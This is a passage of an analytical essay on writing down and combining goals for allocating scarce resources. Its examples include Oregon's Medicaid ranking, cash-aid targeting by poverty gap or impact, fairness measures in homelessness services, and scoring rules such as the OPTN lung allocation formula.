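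A range can represent this kind of judgment. The committee could say that one step of urgency is worth between two and five years of life. Iris and Joel then remain unranked, with or without the extra six months, but Iris would get the lung if her advantage were more than five years. The hospital still has to choose between them, and it can say openly that it uses a lottery for such cases.

Stating the reasons for a decision can also break up a useful agreement. Sunstein argues that people with different principles can often agree on an outcome, as with the sentencing guidelines mentioned earlier, and that demanding a shared theory may prevent that agreement. Similarly, Morton (2014) argues in *Aversion to health inequalities in healthcare prioritisation* that a planner choosing which of two people should get the same benefit needs to know whose claim is stronger, but not by how much. Pressing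 for an exact figure can create needless conflict.

People can agree on a weight for different reasons. In Morton's model, the weight on a person's health gain is the product of two numbers. One is higher for people in worse health, and the other reflects any personal characteristic that planners consider relevant. One planner might favor a deprived district because its residents are sicker, and another because they are poor, yet both could accept a weight of 1.3 for its residents. Morton also suggests that opponents may find it easier to negotiate how much priority nonsmokers should get than to settle whether smokers deserve different treatment in principle.

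The most practical objection is that applicants can learn from published criteria what to claim. Das mentions reports that people seeking homelessness services in Los Angeles lied about their circumstances to improve their scores. In other work, Das and two colleagues showed how an agency can encourage honesty by auditing people's answers afterward. The objection is also weaker for a rule that relies on laboratory tests, which are harder to fake than answers on a form. Secrecy may not prevent gaming either, since experienced caseworkers can probably guess which answers help and coach their clients.

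### Oregon's ranked list

Oregon tested many of these arguments when it ranked medical treatments for Medicaid. In 1989, its legislature created a commission to rank health services from most to least important. Legislators would decide how far down the list the state could afford to go, but they could not change the order. When money ran short, the state would cut the least important services instead of removing people from coverage. *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* is an account of the process by DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the plan.

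The commission asked hundreds of specialists how well thousands of treatments worked. It also held 12 public hearings and about 50 focus groups, and surveyed 1,001 residents on how badly various symptoms affect a person's health. Its first formula compared each treatment's cost with its benefit.

Ranking treatments by cost per healthy year can produce bad priorities. In a hypothetical case, a $50 treatment for a minor complaint provides the equivalent of 0.2 healthy years, at $250 per healthy year, while a $40,000 operation provides eight healthy years, at $5,000 each. The formula ranks the minor treatment far higher, although almost anyone who could have only one of the two would choose the operation. In Oregon, treatment for crooked teeth caused by thumb-sucking ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. Every commissioner disagreed with the list, and the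 commission abandoned the formula.

DiPrete and Coffman conclude that a cost-utility formula can measure the cost of remedying a condition but not the importance of treating it. The data may also have been poor. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared the state's lists with published estimates of cost-effectiveness. The rank correlation was −0.08 for the 1990 list, so the two orders were essentially unrelated, and 0.39 for the 1991 list, which the commission made after dropping the formula. The episode is therefore weak evidence that people reject cost-effectiveness, because the list they rejected did not match other researchers' estimates of it. It is better evidence for openness, since the commissioners could see that something was wrong only because the ranking was explicit.

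The new method sorted treatments into 17 ranked categories. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery from an acute illness came first, and those that barely improve quality of life came last. Commissioners then moved individual items "by hand" where the result still seemed wrong. The order was public, but no formula fully explained it.

Federal lawyers then objected that the survey might have introduced prejudice against people with disabilities, and they required the commission to remove the survey's results. They also ruled out most objective measures of health outcomes. DiPrete and Coffman report that the commissioners' subjective judgment became more important as a result, and that many of the public's values entered the list that way. The legal objection thus led the commission to apply many of its stated values less openly.

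The list took effect in 1994, and critics could follow its changes because the rankings were published. A revision that took effect in 2008 gave each category a numerical weight, including 100 for maternity and newborn care and 40 for treating fatal conditions. The Independence Institute, a free-market think tank, complained that the 2009 list put less emphasis on saving lives than the 2002 list had, and blamed interest groups. The rankings do not show who was responsible for the change.

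The list was less successful at controlling spending. DiPrete and Coffman wrote in 2007 that the funded services cost about 90 percent as much as the whole list would have, because much of the expensive care ranked high. The federal government was also reluctant to let Oregon cut services, so the state turned to restricting eligibility and reducing payments to providers, the two methods the list was supposed to replace. In 2012, according to an Oregon Health Authority fact sheet, federal officials stopped allowing the state to move the funding line if doing so would reduce benefits. The line has not moved since, according to the agency's *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project*. No other state uses such a list.

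The experiment is ending. In a letter to legislators, the Oregon Health Authority (2026) reported that federal officials will no longer let the state deny coverage because a treatment falls below the list's funding line. The change is due by January 1, 2027. The agency's *Notice of Intent* (2026) reports that the list has 641 lines, of which the state funds 470. Some treatments below the funding line meet the state's own definition of medical necessity, but Oregon has denied them for lack of funds. Covering the additional services should raise the rates the state pays to health plans by about 0.7 percent. The list will remain as guidance on which treatments are medically necessary.

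DiPrete and Coffman say public support for Oregon's program never weakened, though they helped run it. Oregon's experience therefore does not show that the public would reject an explicit ranking. The federal government was a greater obstacle, because it restricted the visible way of saving money while less visible ways remained available.

### Publishing a range or an order

An institution that doesn't want to publish exact weights can publish a partial statement of its priorities instead of nothing. Morton finds it hard to imagine a health minister announcing that a year of healthy life counts 80 percent as much for a smoker as for a nonsmoker. But planners who can't agree on a number can often rule out extremes. They might say that a health gain for the most deprived group is worth between 120 and 140 percent of the same gain for the least deprived.

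Planners can also publish only an order of priority, without exact weights. Morton's example is depression treatment in England, with patients divided into nine groups by severity and by whether the illness is transitory, recurrent or chronic. Planners agree, for example, that severe chronic depression is worse than severe recurrent depression, but they don't have to compare moderate recurrent depression with a severe transitory episode. If one group is clearly worse off than another, its health gains must have at least as much weight as the other group's.

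This is enough to settle some choices. Morton measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equivalent to one year in full health. His figures imply these returns from extending treatment to more people:

| Group | QALYs gained per £1 million |
|---|---|
| Severe transitory | 588 |
| Severe chronic | 500 |
| Mild chronic | 107 |

The severe chronic group comes before the mild chronic group under any permitted weights, because it gains more per pound and its weight can't be lower. Of the two severe groups, the transitory one comes first with equal weights, unless a gain for the chronic one is judged to count more than about 1.18 times as much. Planners therefore only need to decide whether the chronic group's relative weight is above or below 1.18.

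Morton then had a computer find every £100 million spending plan that would be best under some permitted set of weights. The choice for four of the nine groups was the same in every plan, so planners could settle those four and concentrate on the other five.

The order achieved this only in combination with a minimum weight. Morton required the lowest-priority group to have at least one-twelfth of the total weight, so no group can count more than four times as much as the lowest. He calls the figure purely illustrative, but an agency that published its order and not its minimum would still be hiding an important value judgment. The method also considers only plans that some weighted sum would choose, so it would never offer the county plan Q, the compromise between town and countryside.

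Partial disclosure leaves some discretion with whoever makes the final choice. An agency can keep a fuller account for auditors, or for a court if the law requires it. But a patient in one of the five unsettled groups could not tell from the published order whether the budget would cover their treatment.

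## Choosing the goals and how to measure them: evidence from aid and housing

Before an agency can set or publish weights, it has to decide which goals to weigh and how to measure each one. These decisions can determine much of the allocation before any weights are set, as they did when hospital software ranked patients by predicted cost instead of illness. Cash aid and homelessness services offer more evidence, because researchers have applied several reasonable measures to the same households.

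### Fewer poor people, or less poverty

The most familiar measure of poverty is the poverty rate, the share of people who live below a set line. Another is the poverty gap, which adds up how far everyone below the line falls short of it. A successful aid program reduces both, but an agency with a fixed budget may pay different people depending on which one it tries to minimize.

Suppose the poverty line is $10 a week, and an agency has $4 to divide among three people who live alone:

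| Person | Weekly consumption | Shortfall | Payment under plan 1 | Payment under plan 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the line | $9 | $1 | $1 | $0 |
| In the middle | $7 | $3 | $3 | $0 |
| Poorest | $2 | $8 | $0 | $4 |

Plan 1 lifts two of the three people to the poverty line, the largest reduction in the poverty rate possible with $4, but gives the poorest person nothing. Plan 2 triples what the poorest person has to live on, but an agency judged by the poverty rate would get no credit for it.

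Both plans reduce the total shortfall from $12 to $8, so the poverty gap gives the agency no reason to favor people near the line. It also gives no reason to favor the poorest if the agency knows exactly what everyone consumes. An agency that wants to put the poorest first could square each shortfall before adding them. The total would then fall from 74 to 64 under plan 1 and to 26 under plan 2.

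In practice, agencies don't know what everyone consumes. Household surveys in poorer countries typically cover between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of the population, and people might misreport their consumption if money depended on their answers. Many programs therefore use a proxy means test, which predicts consumption from things officials can check, such as housing materials.

This uncertainty gives an agency that minimizes the poverty gap a reason to favor people who look poorer. A dollar closes a dollar of the gap only if the recipient is below the line. If 90 percent of people in mud-walled houses and 50 percent of people in brick houses are poor, the next dollar closes an average of 90 cents of the gap in the first group and 50 cents in the second. The agency does best by paying the first group until only 50 percent of its members are still poor, then dividing any remaining money so that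 the two groups' poverty rates stay equal.

*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) proves a general version of this. Let Y be a person's consumption, X the characteristics that officials can observe, t(X) the payment and c the poverty line. After the payments, the two measures are:

Poverty rate = P(Y + t(X) < c)

Poverty gap index = E[max(c − Y − t(X), 0) / c]

If the goal is to reduce the poverty rate, money that leaves someone below the line has no value, and all the value comes from the dollar that takes them to the line. This makes the loss function nonconvex. According to the paper's first theorem, for every bounded nonconvex loss function there is some population in which the best policy gives less of a budget increase to people who look poorer than to people who look richer. The second theorem rules this out for the poverty gap and a broad class of other measures in which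 each dollar is worth no more than the one before. Minimizing the poverty gap also minimizes the highest poverty rate among observable groups.

The first theorem proves only that a bad case exists, so the paper also tested how much the choice matters in practice. It used household surveys from 34 countries that are home to 76 percent of the world's extremely poor people, defined as those living on less than $2.15 a day in 2017 prices. The researchers designed payment rules on 60 percent of each survey and tested them on the rest. With rules that minimize the gap, reducing the poverty rate to 1 percent in every country would cost $211 billion a year. If officials could see everyone's consumption, it would cost $52 billion. Paying everyone $2.15 a day would cost more than five times as much as the targeted payments.

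Rules designed to minimize the poverty rate reduced it no more cheaply than rules designed to minimize the poverty gap. To minimize the rate, the software has to estimate how many people of each type are just below the poverty line, which is harder to learn from a survey than what it needs to minimize the gap. An agency in these countries could therefore adopt the more equitable goal of minimizing the gap and still report its progress as a falling poverty rate. If officials had precise data on consumption, however, they would again have to choose between plan 1 and plan 2.

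The choice of poverty line made a much larger difference. The World Bank now uses a line of $3.00 a day in 2021 prices, and cutting the poverty rate to 1 percent by that standard would cost $347 billion a year, 64 percent more.

The size of the payments also mattered. The researchers tried a standard proxy means test with payments equal to a fifth of what poor people consume on average, roughly what PROGRESA paid. No budget could reduce poverty much with such payments, because most recipients would still be below the line. The same kind of test performed fairly well when the payment size was chosen to reduce the gap. A program with small payments may still do a lot of good, but its goal has to be something other than ending poverty, such as making it easier to bear.

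One objection to any poverty line is that it gives no value to helping someone just above it. The researchers therefore designed other payments to maximize the average logarithm of consumption, which counts a 10 percent increase equally for rich and poor. With the same budgets, the payments that minimized the gap did only 1 percent worse on that measure. The available data rarely allow officials to identify people just above the line, so under both goals most of the money goes to people who look very poor.

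### Accuracy, cost and speed

An agency also has to decide how much to spend on finding the right people. The cheapest targeting method in the study pays everyone in a region the same amount, with separate amounts for urban and rural areas where the data allow. It is simple and hard to cheat, but a poor family in a prosperous district gets the low payment meant for its neighbors. Reaching a 1 percent poverty rate this way costs 45 percent more than with full household data.

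Satellite images cost less than household surveys and can be updated more often, which is useful because families frequently move in and out of poverty. The researchers tested them in Togo, where they could match images to the exact locations of surveyed homes. With satellite data alone, reaching the 1 percent target cost 24 percent less than paying everyone the same amount, but 18 percent more than with survey data.

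The survey was well worth its price for a program this large. Surveying every household would cost an extra $16 million, at about $8 each, and save $272 million in payments. But the cost depends on the number of households, while the savings depend on how much money the program hands out. If the payments were one-twentieth as large and the savings shrank in proportion, the survey would save less than $14 million, which is less than it costs. After a flood or a crop failure, the time spent visiting every household might also do more harm than a less accurate list.

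Some information may be unacceptable to use, however much it would help. The researchers left out ethnicity, tribe, religion and caste because they considered their use ethically and politically questionable, although some real programs have used them. An agency that adopts such a constraint on its rule should write it down along with its goals.

### The people in greatest need, or those who gain most

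The calculations so far assume that a dollar of aid adds a dollar to any recipient's consumption. If some households can do more with the money than others, an agency has to choose between helping those who have least and helping those who will gain most.

Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (*American Economic Review*), studied this choice in rural western Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly had given about $1,000 to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. Adjusted for local purchasing power, as are the remaining Kenyan figures, this was worth $1,871, or about three-quarters of a household's average annual spending. Their 2022 working paper of the same title describes a sample of 4,749 eligible households, some in villages that received the money and some in villages that didn't. Interviewers returned between 9 and 31 months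 after each village's scheduled start date.

The team used 16 facts about each household, such as its size, its livestock and the number of meals eaten the day before, to make two predictions:

1. How much would each member of the household consume without the aid?
2. How much would the aid increase the household's total consumption?

The team made the predictions with random forests, which average the results of many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits households into groups by their characteristics. To avoid testing a model on the data used to train it, the team divided the households into five parts and made the predictions for each part with a model trained on the other four. It repeated this 150 times with different divisions. It then called the half of the sample with the lowest predicted consumption "the most deprived" and the half with the largest predicted gains "the most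 impacted".

Without aid, people in the most deprived half consumed 45 percent less than people in the most impacted half. But the aid raised annual household consumption by $247 in the most deprived half and by $405 in the most impacted half. Only 26 percent of the most deprived households were also among the most impacted, whereas 50 percent would have been if need and benefit had been unrelated.

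Household size was the best predictor of both deprivation and benefit. The most deprived households had three members on average, and those that benefited most had six. Widows made up 36 percent of the people interviewed in the most deprived half, compared with 12 percent in the half that benefited most. A program that chose recipients only by benefit would therefore move money from widows and other small households to large families with more working-age adults.

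How much an agency should do this depends on how much more it values a gain for someone poorer. The team used a standard formula in which the value of consuming y dollars is (1 − e^(−αy))/α, where a higher α means a stronger taste for redistribution. Under this formula, a dollar is worth e^(400α) times as much to someone who consumes $400 less a year, which is about the average difference between the two halves. An agency with enough money for half the households would then choose as follows:

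| α | Relative value of $1 to someone consuming $400 less | Chosen households that are among the most deprived | Chosen households that are among the most impacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 1.5 | 54% | 68% |
| 0.0075 | 20 | 91% | 35% |
| 0.015 | 403 | 96% | 29% |

The α in the second row is close to the value that an experiment in Nairobi found for people's own attitudes to risk. An agency with that α would choose somewhat more of the most impacted households than of the most deprived. Even an agency that valued a dollar 20 times as much for the poorer person would choose 9 percent of its households from outside the most deprived half. This is why Haushofer and colleagues conclude that targeting by deprivation alone makes sense only for planners who are "extremely redistributive."

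That conclusion is about using deprivation as the sole criterion. The decision would be much closer for an agency that had to choose which half to fund. On the averages above, funding the most deprived half is better if a dollar of gain there counts more than about 1.64 times (405/247) as much as a dollar of gain in the other half. Many people who don't consider themselves extreme would accept that weight.

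The differences in benefit are also less certain than the differences in need. When the team repeated the exercise with household assets, the effect of the aid was $34 larger in the most impacted half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −$58 to $123. Poor methods can make the predictions look far better than they are. An ordinary regression predicted that the households it picked would gain $815 in consumption, but they gained $346. The households chosen with random forests gained $439.

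Food security was an exception. The team measured it with an index based on questions such as how often family members had skipped meals or gone to bed hungry in the past week. The aid improved this index by 0.14 in the most deprived half and 0.12 in the most impacted half, a difference well within the margin of error. An agency using this index would see no conflict between need and benefit.

The conflict returned when the team looked at the value of all the food a household consumed, with gains of $73 for the most deprived half and $131 for the most impacted. Every household received the same amount of money, so a large family had to split it among more people. The index reflects how well each person eats, but counts a family of six only once. An agency that wants to reduce hunger for as many people as possible would have to multiply each household's improvement by its number of members.

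The study followed households for less than three years. Haushofer and colleagues also warn that giving aid to those who would benefit most could deepen inequalities. Widows may gain less because they lack opportunities others have, and they might need more support, or support for longer, to catch up. Niehaus co-founded GiveDirectly, was its president until 2017 and was still on its board when the working paper appeared. This is a bigger concern for estimates of how well the charity's transfers work than for comparisons between groups of recipients, but a replication by researchers without such ties would still be useful.

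### Four ways to compare groups

American homelessness services also face a conflict between need and benefit. The federal government tells them to serve the most vulnerable people, but judges them by how many of their clients become homeless again. They also have to treat different groups fairly, and they can measure fairness in several ways.

Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, compared four of them using the records of 3,375 households in one metropolitan area from 2007 to 2014. Each household had received one of three services:

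- Emergency shelter offers a bed for a month or two.
- Rapid rehousing offers a rental home for six months.
- Transitional housing offers up to 24 months of accommodation, with intensive help from a case manager.

An earlier study had used a statistical model to estimate each household's chance of returning to the homelessness system within two years under each service. Mashiat and colleagues counted it as a success when a household did not return.

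Suppose a household's chance of success would be 60 percent with emergency shelter, 70 percent with rapid rehousing and 80 percent with transitional housing, and that it gets rapid rehousing. The four measures are then:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | Actual service minus worst service | 10 points |
| Regret | Best service minus actual service | 10 points |
| Gain | Actual service divided by worst service | 1.17 |
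| Shortfall | Actual service divided by best service | 0.88 |

An allocation is fair by one of these measures if the average result is the same for both groups. All four sound reasonable, but an agency usually can't satisfy them all.

The conflict between improvement and regret follows from simple addition. For any household, the two always add up to the difference between its best and worst service, here 20 points, whichever service it gets. If one group has more at stake on average, equal improvement forces its regret to be higher. In general,

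difference in improvement + difference in regret = difference in average stakes.

Both differences can be zero only if the two groups have the same amount at stake. No algorithm can avoid this constraint, because the equation holds for every possible allocation.

In the homelessness records, the choice of service changed the chance of success by an average of 7 percentage points for households without children and 4 points for those with children. Households with children improved on their worst option by 1.3 points less than other households, but their regret, the shortfall from their best option, was 1.6 points smaller. An advocate for families could cite the smaller improvement as evidence of neglect, and an advocate for single adults could cite the difference in regret. The results for race also depended on the measure, with the allocation favoring Black men over White men by 2 points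 on improvement but favoring White men by 0.9 points on regret.

These differences are small, and they rely on a model's estimates of how people would have fared with services they did not receive. Success is also measured by a proxy, so someone who moves to another city or gives up on asking for help may look the same in the records as someone who found a stable home. But the equation would hold even with perfect data, so better records could change which group looks favored without removing the conflict.

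Which group appears to benefit more can also depend on whether an agency measures improvement as a difference or a ratio. If one group's chance of success rises from 20 to 30 percent and another's rises from 60 to 75 percent, the second group improves more in percentage points (15 versus 10), but the first improves more relative to where it started (1.5 times its original chance versus 1.25 times).

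Transitional housing was the best option for 85 percent of households without children but for only 16 percent of those with children, most of whom did better with rapid rehousing. If both groups received an equal share of transitional housing, many families would get a service that suits them less well. Counting who gets the most intensive service is therefore not enough to judge an allocation.

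Maximizing total success also isn't neutral between groups. Mashiat and colleagues simulated two groups that benefited equally on average from each service, but individual benefits varied more in one group. The allocation with the highest total success gave 65 percent of the more varied group their best service, compared with 46 percent of the other group. The people with the most to gain from a particular service were mostly in the more varied group.

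An agency should report improvement if people are likely to ask how much the program did for each group, and regret if they are likely to ask which group lost more because the best services had too few places. Reporting both would prevent the agency from picking whichever looked better after seeing the results.

### A checklist for writing down goals

1. Describe the result the agency wants for people, without mentioning the data it happens to have. "Fewer people go hungry" is a goal, while "help households with thatched roofs" is a rule based on a proxy.
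2. Decide whether partial progress counts. If it does, don't use a measure that changes only when someone crosses a line.
3. Decide whether to favor people in greater need, people who would benefit more, or some of each. In the last case, state how much more the same gain counts for someone worse off.
4. Specify the units, including whether to count people or households, whether to compare groups by subtracting or dividing, and how long to follow the results.
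5. Name the groups to compare and the baseline for each comparison, such as no help or the best available service.
6. List any information that the rule must not use. For the rest, estimate what more accurate data would cost, how long it would take to collect and whom a cruder method would miss.
7. Try the rule on a few invented cases and then on past records, using at least one rival measure, and look at who gains or loses a place.

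For a cash program, the result might read: "Over the next two years, reduce the total amount by which people fall short of $2.15 a day, counting every person equally. Do not use ethnicity or religion to choose recipients. Report the results for widows separately, compared with what they would have had without the program."

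## Combining the goals into one score or rule

An agency that has written down its goals still needs a rule for choosing when they conflict. The form of the rule matters as well as the weights, because some forms exclude certain options whatever the weights. The hypothetical county's four ambulance plans show this. Each year, P averts ten deaths in town and none in the countryside, R does the reverse, Q averts four in each place and S averts three in each. In the formulas below, T is the number of deaths a plan averts in town and C is the number in the countryside.

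### A weighted sum

The simplest form of scalarization gives each plan the score

w × T + (1 − w) × C,

where w is a number from 0 to 1, and chooses the plan with the highest score. P scores 10w and R scores 10(1 − w). Q scores 4 whatever w is, because 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4. Either w or 1 − w has to be at least 0.5, so P or R always scores at least 5, and Q never wins.

No value of w selects Q, even though Q is on the Pareto frontier. On a graph of the four plans, the straight line from P to R passes through (5, 5), and Q lies below it. A weighted sum misses any option in a dent like this, called a nonconvex part of the frontier. An analyst who tried a thousand values of w would see only P and R, and might tell the county that no compromise exists.

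The dent matters less if an agency can mix its options. If the county could alternate between P and R each year, it would avert an average of five deaths a year in each place, which is better than Q. But a county that has to build ambulance stations can't move them every year.

A weighted sum also commits its user to a constant exchange rate. With w = 0.6, two averted deaths in town always offset three in the countryside, even if giving up those three means that no deaths are averted in the countryside. A weighted sum suits goals that can make up for each other at roughly the same rate across the whole range of options.

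### Distance from an ideal

Another form starts from an ideal point, which combines the best available result on each goal. In the county this is (10, 10), which no plan achieves. The weighted Chebyshev distance of a plan from the ideal is

max{w × (10 − T), (1 − w) × (10 − C)},

and the rule chooses the plan with the smallest distance. With equal weights of 0.5, P and R are each 5 away, S is 3.5 away and Q is 3 away, so Q wins. It wins for any w between 0.375 and 0.625.

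Under this rule, a plan's score depends only on its larger weighted shortfall, so improving on the other goal doesn't change the score. Suppose someone changes Q to avert a fifth death in the countryside without averting fewer in town. With equal weights, the improved plan would tie with the original, because both fall six short in town.

Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, use a version with a tie-breaker. They train software to decide, for example, who gets a place in a training program, and want to reduce two kinds of unfairness between groups. Δ₁ measures how differently the software treats similar people from the two groups, and Δ₂ measures how differently those people fare afterward. For a weight α between 0 and 1, the method finds the policies that minimize

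max{αΔ₁, (1 − α)Δ₂},

and then, if several tie, keeps those with the smallest total Δ₁ + Δ₂. By repeating this for many values of α, it can find the whole frontier, including any part that a weighted sum would miss.

The result also depends on the ideal point. If a new plan averted 20 deaths in town and none in the countryside, the ideal would move to (20, 10), and Q's larger shortfall would grow from 6 to 16. With equal weights, the new plan and P would tie for first at a distance of 5, ahead of Q at 8, and the new plan would win on the tie-breaker. An analyst who kept the ideal at (10, 10) and didn't count results beyond it would still choose Q. The method therefore suits planners who want a balanced compromise and can defend their choice of ideal.

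### Minimums and strict priorities

The county could instead maximize one goal subject to a constraint on the other:

maximize T, subject to C ≥ 4.

P fails the constraint. Q and R both meet it, and Q averts more deaths in town, so Q ranks first. If the county required at least four averted deaths in each place, only Q would remain.

When a rule sets a minimum for one goal, no gain on the other goal can make up for falling below it. Once the minimum is met, further improvement on the constrained goal has no value unless the rule also counts it elsewhere. This suits entitlements, such as a legal right to some emergency service. But the rule needs a fallback because a minimum can be impossible to meet, as it would be if the county required five averted deaths in each place.

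A small change in a minimum can also greatly reduce the total benefit. If the county maximizes total averted deaths without a constraint, it averts ten. Requiring at least one averted death in each place reduces the total to eight, because the county has to switch to Q. Raising the requirement from one to four doesn't reduce the total any further. An agency should calculate the results for several possible minimums before adopting one.

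A strict priority order, also called a lexicographic rule, maximizes the first goal and uses the second only to break ties. If the countryside comes first, the county chooses R. If town comes first, it chooses P, even over a plan that would avert nine deaths in town and fifty in the countryside. When estimates are precise, exact ties are rare and the lower goals hardly ever matter. Sorting results into broad bands gives the lower goals more influence, but the choice of plan can then depend on where the cutoffs between bands are set.

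A strict priority can be easy to overlook in a more complicated method. Bian and colleagues first find the frontier for their two kinds of unfairness, then choose the policy on it with the greatest benefit or revenue. This rules out any policy that is even slightly less fair on both measures than another available policy, however large its benefit. If a perfectly fair policy exists, the method selects it no matter how much benefit or revenue is lost. The researchers report only a modest loss of revenue in their own data, but an agency with different data could lose much more.

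### Favoring the worse off by degrees

Alpha-fairness lets a planner adjust how strongly a rule favors whoever has least. If s_i is the benefit to person or group i, the rule maximizes

Σ s_i^(1−α) / (1 − α),

or Σ log(s_i) when α is exactly 1. At α = 0 this is the total benefit. At α = 1 it is called proportional fairness, and as α approaches infinity the rule maximizes the benefit of whoever is worst off. The scores for the county's plans are:

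| Plan | α = 0 (total) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 (proportional) | α → ∞ (worst off) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P or R | 10 | 6.3 | −∞ | 0 |
| Q | 8 | 8 | 2.8 | 4 |
| S | 6 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 3 |

Q ranks first when α is above about 0.24. When α is 1 or more, a plan that gives nothing to one place scores negative infinity, so any plan that gives something to both places ranks above it.

A planner can choose α by deciding how much more a small extra benefit should count for someone who has less. If one person has 2 units and another has 8, the benefit counts 4^α times as much for the first person, so it counts equally for both at α = 0, four times as much for the first at α = 1 and 16 times as much at α = 2. The α in the Kenyan cash study also measured a taste for redistribution, but the extra weight depended on the difference between two people's consumption rather than the ratio, so the two sets of α values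 are not interchangeable.

*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations* (Li, Motoki and Zhang, 2024) applies alpha-fairness to companies that buy electricity on behalf of many small users. Maximizing the users' total surplus (the value of the energy to them minus what they pay) can send far more energy to households and businesses that are willing and able to pay more. The paper uses two measures of the tradeoff. The price of fairness is the share of the total that a planner gives up for a fairer allocation, which is 20 percent if the county chooses Q over P. The price of efficiency is how much worse the worst-off person or group does than under the worst-off rule. For P it is 100 percent, because P averts no deaths in the countryside, while the worst-off rule averts four.

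Proportional fairness is named after a test that the percentage gains and losses from moving to any other allocation should add up to zero or less. The allocation with the best proportional score passes this test when planners can blend options smoothly, but it can fail when they have only a few options. For example, Q has the best proportional score, but moving from Q to P would raise the town's benefit by 150 percent and cut the countryside's by 100 percent, a sum of +50.

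The planner also has to decide whose benefits to compare. The calculation above treats town and countryside as equals, even if 95 percent of the county lives in town. A rule applied to individual residents could give a very different answer.

One value of α may not suit every shortage. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) considers whether scarce ventilators should go first to the worst-off patients or to those whose treatment would add most to the total benefit. When there are almost enough ventilators for everyone, the two policies have nearly the same average result, so the paper favors helping the worst off first. As supply shrinks, it increasingly favors maximizing the total benefit. A hospital could apply this by deciding before a crisis at what supply level it would switch policies.

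### Why a lung weight needs its scale

The weights in a sum say little until someone knows the scales they multiply. The composite allocation score for donor lungs is a good example. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for sharing organs in the United States, and OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the formulas in effect since May 7, 2026, after a change that raised the weight on placement efficiency from 10 to 15. A candidate can get up to 100 points:

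| Part of the score | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Expected survival on the waiting list over one year (shorter survival earns more) | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 23.61 |
| Patient access (children and past living donors) | 23.61 |
| Placement efficiency (being near the donor hospital) | 15 |
| Biology that makes a match hard to find | 14.17 |

For candidates aged 12 and over, the points for waiting-list survival are

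23.61 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24,

where d is the number of days, out of the next 365, that the candidate can expect to live without a transplant. Placement efficiency depends on the distance from the donor hospital in nautical miles:

| Miles | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 250 | 400 | 1,000 | 5,181 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 15 | 14.70 | 13.20 | 13.05 | 12.90 | 12.75 | 3.75 | 0 |

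Between neighboring distances in the table, the points fall in a straight line.

Suppose one candidate is 50 miles away and can expect 300 days without a transplant, while another is 1,000 miles away and can expect 60. For the distant candidate, 1 − 60/365 is 0.8356, and 25 to that power is 14.73. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 24 gives 0.572, and multiplying by 23.61 gives 13.50 points. If the two are equal in every other way, the scores compare as follows:

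| Candidate | Waiting-list points | Distance points | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 miles away, 300 days | 0.76 | 14.70 | 15.46 |
| 1,000 miles away, 60 days | 13.50 | 3.75 | 17.25 |
| 1,000 miles away, 90 days | 10.14 | 3.75 | 13.89 |

The distant candidate gets the lungs with 60 days left but loses them with 90. The break-even point is about 75 days.

Suppose OPTN kept every weight but made the distance points fall in a straight line, from 15 at the donor hospital to 0 at 5,181 miles. The distant candidate with 90 days would then outrank the nearby candidate, with 22.24 points to 15.62. The break-even point would move from 75 days to about 193, even though placement efficiency would still have a weight of 15.

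The shape of a scale also determines where a difference matters. Increasing the distance from 150 to 400 miles lowers a candidate's score by 0.30 points, while increasing it from 400 to 650 lowers the score by 3.75. A candidate who can expect 60 days gets 3.37 more points than one who can expect 90, but the difference between 300 and 330 days is only 0.41 points. A point from one scale always offsets a point from the other, but the number of miles that offsets one day varies along the scales.

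A score can give two goals equal weights and still count a day of life differently for each. Survival before and after a lung transplant both have a weight of 23.61, but the points for survival after a transplant rise in a straight line over five years, while the points for survival before it rise faster the less time a candidate has left. For a candidate who can expect to live 60 days without new lungs, losing one of those days adds as many points as gaining about ten days of life after the operation. For a candidate who can expect 300 days, it adds as many as gaining 1.2 days.

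A large enough weight can also turn part of a sum into a strict priority. A candidate who joined the list before turning 18 gets 18.89 points, which is more than the entire distance scale. If two candidates differ only in distance and in whether they joined before 18, the one who did always ranks first. An agency that publishes its weights should therefore also publish the scales, preferably with a few worked comparisons.

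### Keeping regions in a shared system

Many organ allocation systems started with separate regional waiting lists. A shared list can save organs that would go to waste because no compatible patient is waiting nearby. It can also leave a region with many donors worse off, because its organs go to patients elsewhere.

A regional participation constraint requires that each region do at least as well in the shared system as it would alone. Okada (2026) studies this constraint in *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, using a model in which patients and organs arrive at random, patients may drop out before they get an organ, and every organ must be used immediately or discarded.

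In one example, region 1 has five times as many organs as region 2, while region 2 has five times as many patients who would gain 2 units of benefit from a transplant. Both regions have the same number of patients who would gain 1 unit. A list that maximizes only total benefit ranks all of region 2's high-benefit patients above region 1's low-benefit patients. This sends so many organs out of region 1 that its average benefit falls below what it would be if the region kept its own organs.

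Okada's method maximizes total benefit without letting that happen. It can also apply a minimum to each type of patient within a region. The average benefit per patient is:

| Patients | Separate lists | Shared list, minimum for each region | Shared list, minimum for each type of patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1, high benefit | 0.800 | 0.897 | 0.800 |
| Region 1, low benefit | 0.265 | 0.167 | 0.265 |
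| Region 2, high benefit | 0.079 | 0.228 | 0.209 |
| Region 2, low benefit | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

With the regional minimum, region 1's overall average does not change, while region 2's nearly triples. But much of this gain comes from low-benefit patients in region 1, whose chance of a transplant falls from about 26 to 17 percent. Protecting every type of patient prevents that loss but reduces total benefit by 4.4 percent. The constraint has to specify which patients it protects, because a region's average can stay the same even when some of its residents are worse off.

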